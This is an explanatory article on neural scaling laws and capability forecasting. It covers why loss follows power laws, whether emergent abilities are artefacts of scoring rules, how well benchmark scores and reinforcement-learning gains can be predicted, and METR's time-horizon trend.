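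Changing the training data is a good way to tell these theories apart. If the cause lies in skill frequencies, the dimension of the data or the statistics of language, different data should generally give different exponents. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that the exponents are fixed, and that changes to the data or the network's design affect only the constants that multiply the power laws.

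*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) trained small networks on random walks around a random graph, which contain no power laws. The loss still followed a power law, so a power law in the data can't be the only possible cause. The paper also trained networks on text from increasingly simple language models. The exponent for model size changed steadily with the complexity of the text, while the exponent for data stayed near 0.5. The stable data exponent fits the universality hypothesis, though its value is well above 1/3, but the changing exponent for model size does not.

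The two exponents in the Chinchilla formula also help compare the theories. Bahri and colleagues' simplest models give the same exponent for parameters and data, while the quantization model gives a smaller one for data. Michaud and colleagues found that Hoffmann's published exponents, 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, fitted their quantization model slightly better, though they thought the evidence across studies was too messy to decide. But the 0.28 came from the faulty fit, and the corrected exponents are about 0.35 and 0.37, whereas the quantization model would predict 0.26 for data. The Chinchilla exponents therefore support the dimension theory, but the staggered drops in token losses support something like the quantization model. No single theory yet accounts for both, so more than one mechanism may be involved.

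### What averaging can't do

Averaging does not remove systematic errors. For example, Kaplan and colleagues tuned their small models poorly, which inflated the models' losses. Testing those models on more text would only have measured the inflated losses more precisely.

A smooth curve may also bend or stop being smooth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a scaling law as "a local empirical model" that should not be treated as a universal theorem. In the quantization model, for example, the list of skills might run out, or the rarest skills might be much rarer than the power law implies. Results from small models would not show this, because small models never learn the skills that far down the list. Michaud and colleagues tested seven Pythia models, and the largest did not fit the power law that described the other six.

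An average also leaves out most of what a forecaster of capabilities wants to know. In the worked example, a forecast of the mean loss that is off by 0.2% at 100 skills misses by 0.003, which is more than learning the next skill would change the loss. Even a forecast this accurate can't show whether the model has that skill.

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* that forecasters should look at the losses on individual tokens, because two models with the same mean loss can have high losses on different tokens. Their results suggest that this helps only a little. Token losses accounted for about 10% of their method's improvement over a standard one, and the rest came from using a more flexible model and earlier task scores.

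### Averaging and optimization

Pretraining directly reduces the loss, but that alone evidently doesn't explain why the average loss follows a smooth curve. Training also reduces the loss on individual tokens, and Wang and colleagues found that those losses stay flat and then drop. Averaging helps even without direct optimization. Hu and colleagues note that task performance averaged over many domains follows a smooth curve, although individual tasks may improve, stall or get worse.

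Optimization still matters because it reliably pushes the average loss down and influences the order in which a model learns skills. Training to reduce the mean loss favors the skills that help with the most predictions. In the worked example, the most common skill accounts for 32% of all predictions. If models learned skills in a random order, the mean loss would drop suddenly whenever a model learned that skill, and the losses of small models would be a poor guide to those of large ones.

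Loss is probably predictable both because it is an average and because pretraining steadily lowers it. A rate of misbehavior can also be an average, over thousands of conversations, but pretraining does not steadily lower it.

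## Why does a predictable loss not give predictable task scores?

A good forecast of loss often doesn't give a good forecast of benchmark scores, even though loss and scores are both averages that depend on the same kind of token probabilities. One reason is that scoring rules turn small changes in probability into large changes in score. Models also seem to gain some abilities abruptly, or partly by luck.

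### Emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The score stays near chance up to some model size, then rises well above chance. Extrapolating from small models can't predict such an ability, because their scores show no trend.

They collected dozens of examples from earlier papers. One was Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without the changes they had proposed, so the problem was apparently scale.

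Some techniques also helped only large models. Prompting a model to write out its intermediate steps improved its answers to math problems only if the model was trained with more than roughly 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning on instructions made models with 8 billion or fewer parameters worse at new tasks but improved much larger ones.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability *p*^20.

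| Probability of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 4 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.2 | 82% |

Early progress barely shows up in accuracy. Going from *p* = 0.70 to *p* = 0.80 removes a third of the wrong tokens, but accuracy only rises from 0.08% to 1%. On a test of 200 questions, the model with *p* = 0.70 would get every question wrong about 85% of the time.

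Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy on four-digit addition jumped at the largest size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same answers fell smoothly as the models got larger. When they generated more test problems, they found that even the smallest model got some answers right.

They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that other researchers had identified there appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, neither of which gives partial credit. This figure is suggestive, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results use those two rules. In a third test, they made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

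Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was falling while the scores were still near chance, but they couldn't tell from this at what model size the scores would start to rise. They also pointed out that jumps occur on classification tasks, which don't require a model to get a long answer exactly right.

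Even if the scoring rule fully explains a jump, the score can be hard to forecast. Near *p* = 0.95, an error of one percentage point in *p* moves the predicted accuracy from 36% to 29% or 44%. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true. If 95% of tokens are right on average, accuracy could be anywhere from 0%, if every answer has one wrong token, to 95%, if all the wrong tokens fall in one answer out of 20. A forecaster therefore needs to know both how common errors are and how they cluster.

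### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found jumps that remained when they changed the scoring rule. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 benchmarks throughout training. On eight benchmarks, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam benchmark, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems), all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve.

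They rescored the two exam benchmarks with measures that give partial credit. The probability that the models gave the correct option showed the same threshold. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, improved before the threshold, but this didn't show that the models were learning answers. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on an arbitrary option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option 25% scores 0.75 (lower is better). A model can therefore halve its score just by becoming less confident. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75.

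This weakens Schaeffer and colleagues' finding that the jumps in the scores of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. The loss on the correct answer has a similar flaw. It can fall because a model learns what kind of answer fits the question, which also lowers the loss on wrong answers.

Other reviewers also think the scoring rule is only part of the explanation. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, argues that discontinuities remain in tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points to sharp transitions during training, both in the losses on single examples and in models' internal representations. The four benchmarks used by Du and colleagues cover only two kinds of task, exams and math problems, but they are enough to show that a smoother score doesn't always reveal a smooth trend.

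### Why the wrong options matter

A multiple-choice answer needs only one choice, so errors can't compound as they do over 20 tokens. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point at which these scores become unpredictable. They broke the calculation into steps:

1. The model gives the correct option a log probability, which is the loss on that option with the sign reversed.
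2. Exponentiating this gives an ordinary probability, out of everything the model might have written.
3. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct option's share.
4. The option with the largest share becomes the model's answer, which scores 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

They ran five families of open models on twelve benchmarks and measured, for each question, how closely the result of each step followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of questions. Step 2 didn't change this figure, because they used rank correlations and exponentiating doesn't change the order. After step 3, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high, and step 4 lowered the correlations further. The Brier score was hardly better than the share from step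 3. They found similar patterns on the other benchmarks.

Step 3 does so much damage because it brings in the probabilities of the wrong options. Here is an invented example with three models and one four-option question:

| | Small model | Medium model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
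| Probability of the other two, combined | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Loss on the correct option | 3.22 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
| Correct option's share | 50% | 40% | 60% |
| Model's answer | Right | Wrong | Right |

The loss on the correct option falls at every step, but the answer goes from right to wrong and back. To predict the answer, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question. The average probability of the wrong options isn't enough, because the model gets a question wrong only when a single wrong option is more probable than the correct one. Schaeffer and colleagues found that right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as compute grows, which might help a forecaster. But for any given probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude.

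Part of the drop at step 4 occurs because each answer is scored 0 or 1. Suppose the largest fifth of the models get a question right and all the smaller ones get it wrong. The pattern is perfectly regular, but the correlation between score and compute is only about 0.69, because the score jumps from 0 to 1 instead of rising gradually. This doesn't explain the drop at step 3, where the share is continuous. The correlations are also for single questions. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that shifts among wrong options don't simply cancel out over a whole benchmark, but their correlations don't measure how far off a forecast of the total score would be.

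If many questions have a tempting wrong answer that models start choosing at about the same size, the score on the whole benchmark can fall as models grow. In 2022, the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest, collected tasks on which larger models did worse. Other researchers soon found that some of these trends were U-shaped, with scores recovering in still larger models. GPT-4's reversal of the trend on Hindsight Neglect fits this pattern. When a trend reverses, extending it from smaller models gets even the direction of change wrong. Lourie and colleagues count inverse and U-shaped trends among the reasons that scaling laws for tasks have had mixed success, and mention a meta-analysis in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

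### Luck in a single training run

A graph of scores against model size usually shows just one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Each of the 200 had a different random seed, which set its initial parameters and the order of its training data. At many sizes the networks split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

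The average score rose fairly smoothly with size because the share of successful runs grew gradually, but the most common score jumped. Suppose that successful runs score 95%, failed runs score 5%, and the share of successes rises from 40% to 60%. The average then rises from 41% to 59%, while the most common score goes from 5% to 95%. A researcher with one run at each size might see either a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the random seeds.

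The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so strict scoring did not cause the split. They also found a real threshold in network size. One-layer networks never learned to add the longer numbers, however wide they were, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers. Most runs did not succeed until the networks were considerably larger, so a researcher with one run per size would probably have put the threshold too high.

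Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took a version of the open model Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then continued training it on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, some models scored near zero because they had not learned to answer in the required format, and the rest scored 25% or more. The models' training losses formed a single smooth cluster, with no sign of the split. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format every time from the same mixture.

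Zhao and colleagues attribute sudden rises on MMLU mainly to models learning the multiple-choice format. If they are right, the MMLU threshold that Du and colleagues found might have little to do with knowledge. Du and colleagues thought the difficulty of the questions was a more likely cause. A reading-comprehension benchmark with a similar format showed no threshold, which supports their view.

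Luck can also make average scores fall as models get larger. On a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of model size because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept getting better.

It is unclear how much of this applies to the largest models, which developers can't afford to train 80 times. Wang and colleagues found that losses on individual tokens dropped at about the same point in training regardless of the seed. Seeds may matter most on tasks that differ from the training data, such as adding longer numbers. If so, differences between seeds would add little error to forecasts of general knowledge but more to forecasts of performance on unfamiliar problems.

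### Equal loss, similar abilities

Although scores are hard to predict from model size, they are closely related to loss. When Du and colleagues plotted scores against loss, their three model sizes fell on the same curve. A small model with a lot of training scored about the same as a large model with less training and the same loss. The same was true of 28 smaller models that they trained separately. In published results for Meta's LLaMA models, they found one exception early in training, when the largest model did worse than smaller ones with the same loss.

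Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, extended this to different network designs. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Some used Llama's design, a transformer like most language models, and others used Mamba, which processes text in a very different way. The loss on general text, Lₓ, and the loss on the correct answers to test questions, Lᵧ, were related by

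Lᵧ ≈ K(Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + Eᵧ

where Eₓ and Eᵧ are the lowest losses that a model trained on that data could reach, and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the network's design, its size or the optimizer settings hardly moved this curve. Changing the pretraining data moved it a lot. The losses on MMLU for models with about 420 million parameters, each trained on about 8 billion tokens, show the difference:

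| Pretraining data | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 2.14 | 2.24 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | 4.51 | 4.46 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 5.04 | 5.33 |

All six models had average losses between 3.41 and 3.63 on five collections of general text. A forecaster could not have predicted from those losses alone that some would do much better than others on MMLU.

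Lourie and colleagues conclude that models with the same loss have the same capabilities as long as the pretraining data is the same, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on the correct answer, which leaves out the wrong options. Their Mamba model never beat chance on ARC-Challenge, although its loss on the correct answers followed the curve as well as it did on any other test. Du and colleagues provide better evidence on actual scores, as does a smaller check by Lourie and colleagues, who found that two versions of the transformer had similar accuracy at equal loss on several easy benchmarks. The split among Zhao and colleagues' 80 models, whose training losses formed one cluster, suggests that there are exceptions. Models with equal loss on the same data probably have similar abilities in most cases, but luck matters more on tasks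 they have only just begun to learn.

This relationship helps predict a model's abilities only once another model trained on the same data has reached the same loss and been tested. Du and colleagues' 28 smaller models all still scored near chance on the four hardest benchmarks. A forecaster who had only those models could have predicted the loss of a larger one, and could have expected every model with that loss to get a similar MMLU score, but could not have known whether that score would be 25% or 60%.

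Once a threshold is known, a scaling law for loss does help. With a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues write the loss of a model with N parameters as L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the floor and N₀ and α are fitted constants. If an ability appears when the loss falls below η, the model needs at least

N = N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α)

parameters. The formula for loss supplies every number here except η, and Du and colleagues could measure η only because some of their models had already passed it. Nor does their figure of 2.2 carry over to models with a different tokenizer or different training data.

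A researcher choosing between two network designs doesn't need to know η. As Lourie and colleagues point out, if the data stays the same, the design that needs less compute to reach a given loss also needs less compute to gain the abilities that come with that loss. But a developer about to train a model with a lower loss than any before it usually wants to know what the model will be able to do. The loss forecast isn't enough to predict abilities that earlier models have shown no sign of.

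## Has forecasting task scores from smaller models improved since 2022?

Researchers have become much better at forecasting a larger model's benchmark scores when it is trained with the same method as the smaller ones. Forecasts have improved less across models published by different developers. There is little public evidence that they have improved for new frontier models, whose scores depend heavily on reinforcement learning.

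### GPT-4's coding forecast

The best-known early forecast is the one that OpenAI made for GPT-4 on HumanEval, the set of Python problems. It fitted a power law to smaller models:

−mean(log pass rate) = αC^(−k)

C is training compute, α and k are fitted constants, and a problem's pass rate is the share of the model's attempts that pass. OpenAI averaged over groups of problems because results on a single problem sometimes get worse with scale.

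Mean log pass rate is related to benchmark score, but two models with the same mean log pass rate can have different scores. A model that passes each of two problems 50% of the time has a mean log pass rate of −0.69 and a score of 50%. A model that passes one of them 90% of the time and the other 28% of the time has about the same mean log pass rate, but its score is 59%.

The logarithm also helps explain why OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The logarithm of zero is undefined, and a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will usually score zero unless someone samples tens of thousands of answers. OpenAI plotted the third-easiest group, where it could measure the pass rates of several smaller models accurately.

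### Models trained by one method

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) forecast task accuracy in two steps. They trained a "ladder" of small models, used it to predict a larger model's loss on the correct answers to a task, and then predicted accuracy from that loss. The loss can be predicted even while accuracy is near chance, because it often falls smoothly.

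According to Krajewski et al., this gave strong fits on multiple-choice benchmarks, but it is unclear which loss to use when a model has to write a program or a free-form answer. Errors from the two steps can also add up. If accuracy changes by 5 points for every 0.1 change in loss, an error of 0.05 in the loss forecast shifts the accuracy forecast by 2.5 points, on top of any error in the second step.

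Krajewski et al. instead predicted accuracy directly from compute:

−log Q = A/C^α

This has the same form as OpenAI's formula, but Q is the ordinary benchmark score, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero. The formula gives an S-shaped curve. With α = 0.2, successive tenfold increases in compute would take a score from 1% to 5%, 16%, 31% and 48%.

They trained 130 models with up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on twelve benchmarks. When they fitted the formula to the runs that used less compute and predicted the scores of those that used more, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. It ranged from 0.5 points on a set of science questions to 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. A more flexible curve had an average error of 2.5 points. These are good results, since the longest extrapolation they tested was a 6.7-fold increase in compute,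 which would raise a score from 31% to 45% in the example above.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used successively smaller sets of models, all trained with less compute than Pythia-12B, to predict that open model's pass rate. The forecasts were useful as long as the set included models with at least about 1/100 of Pythia-12B's compute. When all the models were below that level, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable.

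For benchmarks on which small models score near zero, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give the models help. In the simplest version, they put part of a worked solution in the prompt and measure how accuracy rises as they reveal more of it. They then fit a joint formula, which in simplified form is

accuracy = σ(β₁ log C + β₂H + β₃)

where H is the amount of help, the β terms are fitted constants, and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The formula assumes that help and compute trade off at a constant rate. Suppose that seeing half the solution is worth as much as 100 times more compute, and that a small model scores 50% with that help. The forecast for a model with 100 times its compute and no help is then also 50%.

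They tested this on the Delphi models, using a stronger form of help in which a second model that can see the solution influences each token the small model writes. The largest Delphi model scored 25.9% on GSM8K, while every model with less than a tenth of its compute scored between 0.5% and 2%. Using only models with at most 1/1,000 of the largest model's compute, they predicted its score to within 3 points. A standard curve fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low, and a forecast of no change from the small models' scores would have missed by about 24 points.

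Across several model families and three math and general-knowledge benchmarks, forecasts using simpler hints had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard curve. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the standard curve can be less accurate than assuming no change. In one case, it predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%. Assuming no change from the smaller models' near-zero scores would have missed by at most about 12 points, while the forecast using hints missed by 3.

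Hinted forecasts also require worked solutions, which will be harder to get for problems at the limit of what anyone can solve. They need several training runs at each model size too. When van Adrichem and colleagues used one run per size, their average error on the Delphi models rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The largest models already existed when they developed the method, so this was a weaker test than a forecast registered in advance.

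For a fixed training method, forecasting has clearly improved since GPT-4. The main gain is that researchers can now forecast ordinary scores on many benchmarks, sometimes from models that fail almost every question. Accuracy, which was already high on the problems OpenAI chose, has improved less.

### Why most tasks can still look irregular

These successes seem to conflict with *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025), which re-examined published results on 46 tasks. After a simple transformation of the loss, accuracy rose along a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or had no trend.

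Small changes in setup could also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean scaling law in another's. The two groups used different network designs and question formats, and the first gave its models fewer answers to choose from. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one group found no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

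The choice of text used to measure loss can even reverse which training data looks better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of answering questions in conversation. The RedPajama models did better when models were compared at equal loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when the comparison was at equal loss on computer code.

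Both sets of findings can be right, partly because they rest on different standards. Lourie, Hu and Cho count a sudden rise as irregular because it doesn't fit a straight line, but an S-shaped curve may fit it well. Krajewski et al. also made their task easier by choosing popular benchmarks, keeping the training method fixed, and fitting their formula only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance.

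A forecast can also have a small error on a task with no trend. If scores on a task vary between 29% and 33% regardless of model size, a forecast of 31% is never off by more than 2 points. The forecast would look accurate in a table of average errors, even though the task would not count as one that follows a scaling law.

Lourie, Hu, Cho and two colleagues also built a forecasting method that doesn't assume a particular curve. They trained a small neural network on 9,504 records of how accuracy changed during training. Given the first 20% of a new training run, the network predicts scores for the rest. Hu and colleagues report that its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped curve, even though they gave the curve the model's true future loss.

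The older method, the standard curve, was only slightly more accurate than a naive forecast that always guessed the average score from past training runs. On MMLU, the naive forecast missed by 3.9 points, the standard curve by 3.6 and the network by 2.0, so most of the improvement over the naive forecast came from the network. On BoolQ, the three errors were 7.0, 6.5 and 5.3 points, so even the network still had plenty of room for improvement.

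The network also gave ranges meant to contain 80% of outcomes, and these ranges contained 77.6%. But it forecasts how a training run will continue based on the start of that same run. A developer deciding whether to begin an expensive run needs a forecast based on smaller models.

The 39% figure is a good reason not to assume that a new task will follow a simple law. It is a poor estimate of how often forecasts fail, because it comes from one set of experiments and one kind of curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe the unreliability as a feature of current practice that better techniques might overcome.

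### Models from many developers

A model family usually comes in only three to five sizes, too few to show the shape of a sharp rise in scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined data from 77 models in 21 families. They reduced each model's scores on common benchmarks to a few numbers that summarize its abilities. Within each family, these numbers rose steadily with the logarithm of compute, though the same compute produced higher numbers in some families than in others. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these numbers to scores on a harder task.

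With so many models, several apparently sudden jumps turned out to be smooth S-shaped rises that were predictable from weaker models. Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, which carries out tasks over many steps, by fitting the curve only to models weaker than GPT-3.5. But their prediction relied on GPT-4's own scores on simpler benchmarks. Anyone forecasting before GPT-4 existed would have had to predict those scores too, and any error in them would have carried over to the agent forecast.

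*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the highest score developers can realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. The researchers used scores from thousands of models to draw a curve meant to lie above 98% of the scores at each level of compute. At 10^24 pretraining operations, the estimated limit was 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on a set of hard math problems.

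They fitted the curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next, usually about three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. A share of 96% would still mean that twice as many models as expected scored above the curve (4% instead of 2%). On the math problems, the curve kept moving up over time because newer models scored higher with the same pretraining compute.

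Accounting for compute reduced the error less than one might expect. Over the six benchmarks, the curve missed the intended share by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a single limit for all models. Zhang and colleagues tested only levels of compute found in both periods, so we can learn little from their results about models larger than any before.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to compare models with little compute and without running the benchmark. The researchers give each model an expert's solution and measure how well it predicts each token, for instance by checking whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions. A model may assign high probability to the right steps even if it could not have found them itself.

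This produced 80 measures. Patel and colleagues used scores on four benchmarks to learn how to combine the measures, then ranked 18 models on two other benchmarks. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for the models' loss on web text. The low figure for loss is unsurprising because the models had different training data. Patel and colleagues also used the measures to extrapolate accuracy over an 18-fold increase in training compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

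Predictions across mixed public models have therefore improved, but much of the improvement is in estimating what existing models can do. The ranking method requires running a finished model on the solutions, and Ruan and colleagues' method requires that model's scores on other benchmarks. Only a limit like the one Zhang and colleagues estimated applies to a model that hasn't been trained yet, and a particular model may fall well short of that limit because it describes what developers could achieve.

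### New frontier models

Post-training barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, so a forecast based on pretraining could be fairly accurate. Developers now train models extensively with reinforcement learning on math, coding and other tasks, rewarding them for correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

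Khatri and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of problems a model solves as this training continues:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In their largest test, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) of training a model with 8 billion parameters. The model's scores over the next 50,000 hours closely followed the forecast. They also fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of training a larger model, and it forecast the scores up to 45,000 hours similarly well.

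This shows that reinforcement learning can be stable enough to forecast, which was not obvious beforehand. But predicting the result of doubling a run's length is much easier than predicting a model with 1,000 times the compute. With B = 2, a run has made 94% of its total gain when its compute reaches four times C_mid, and 98% at eight times. If the total gain is 40 points, that doubling adds less than 2 points. Repeated runs of the same method differed by about 2 points in their estimated ceilings, so a forecast of no change would do nearly as well as the curve.

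The forecasts also depended on technical details. In one experiment, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that looked better early in training had lower ceilings, and some became unstable in longer runs. As with pretraining loss, forecasting partly required finding a training method that behaves predictably.

Khatri and colleagues measured success on 1,000 math problems held back from the training set, so the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. They saw related gains on a separate math competition but left open how well the forecasts extend to other tasks. In some runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while scores on the held-back problems kept rising.

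In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the forecasts on a wider range of tasks. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then extended the runs to 350 steps, which took nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for math and for the average over all benchmarks, but less reliable for coding and planning.

They also compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale, which has no ceiling. Both fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly and often looked nearly identical, so the early data gave little indication of which would predict later scores better. After step 200, the model trained only on math stayed closer to the straight line, while the model trained on math and code leveled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

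A forecast based on tests of one model may also get the direction of change wrong for another. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same math problems, both got better at math, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

The public evidence from frontier developers is weaker. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports "smooth, predictable gains" from reinforcement learning, including on tasks not used in training. It graphs the rising scores but gives no advance forecast or error figure. Smooth gains are easier to forecast, but they don't show that anyone forecast them accurately. In the same training, a penalty on long reasoning led to an abrupt change on some tests. The model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later lengthened its reasoning again.

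To forecast a new frontier model's scores from those of smaller models, a developer would have to account for both pretraining and reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws cover the two stages separately, since pretraining laws take the model's later use as given and post-training laws take the starting model as given. The paper studies the stages together in chess, by training models on human games and then improving them through reinforcement learning.

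For frontier models, the clearest progress is therefore in predicting how a reinforcement learning run will continue on problems similar to the ones it trains on. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it planned to register forecasts for various capabilities before future large training runs. Published forecasts of that kind, with their errors, would be much better evidence than smooth curves drawn after the results are known.

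## Does a trend in overall ability show which tasks a model can do?

Forecasters who can't see a developer's internal results often extend a trend in overall ability from earlier models to the next one. The best-known trend is in the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. The trend predicts average success on many similar tasks fairly well, but is much worse at predicting success on any single task.

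### From human working times to a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, introduced the measure in March 2025. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays experienced people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person finishes in one hour and another in four counts as a two-hour task. A model attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results.

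METR next fits a curve that relates success to task length. In the notation of Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, it is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here *t* is the length of the task, *p* is the probability that the model completes it, α is the model's overall ability, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the length at which *p* is one half. With β = 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, the curve gives:

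| Length of task, compared with the 50% horizon | Expected success |
|---|---|
| One sixteenth | 92% |
| One quarter | 77% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 23% |
| 16 times | 8% |

The 80% horizon in this example is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long a model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. The people METR times are also new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours, and someone who knew the project might need less.

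### How solid the trend is

In METR's first results, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. With the new tasks, the estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

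The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This makes sense because timing every task with people who are twice as slow would double every horizon without changing the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had timed stronger people on the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not check whether it had.

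Estimates for recent models are especially rough. METR's 2026 set has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and estimated the times for the other 26. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

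Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of AI capabilities and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: METR's horizon, an index of math benchmarks, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models.

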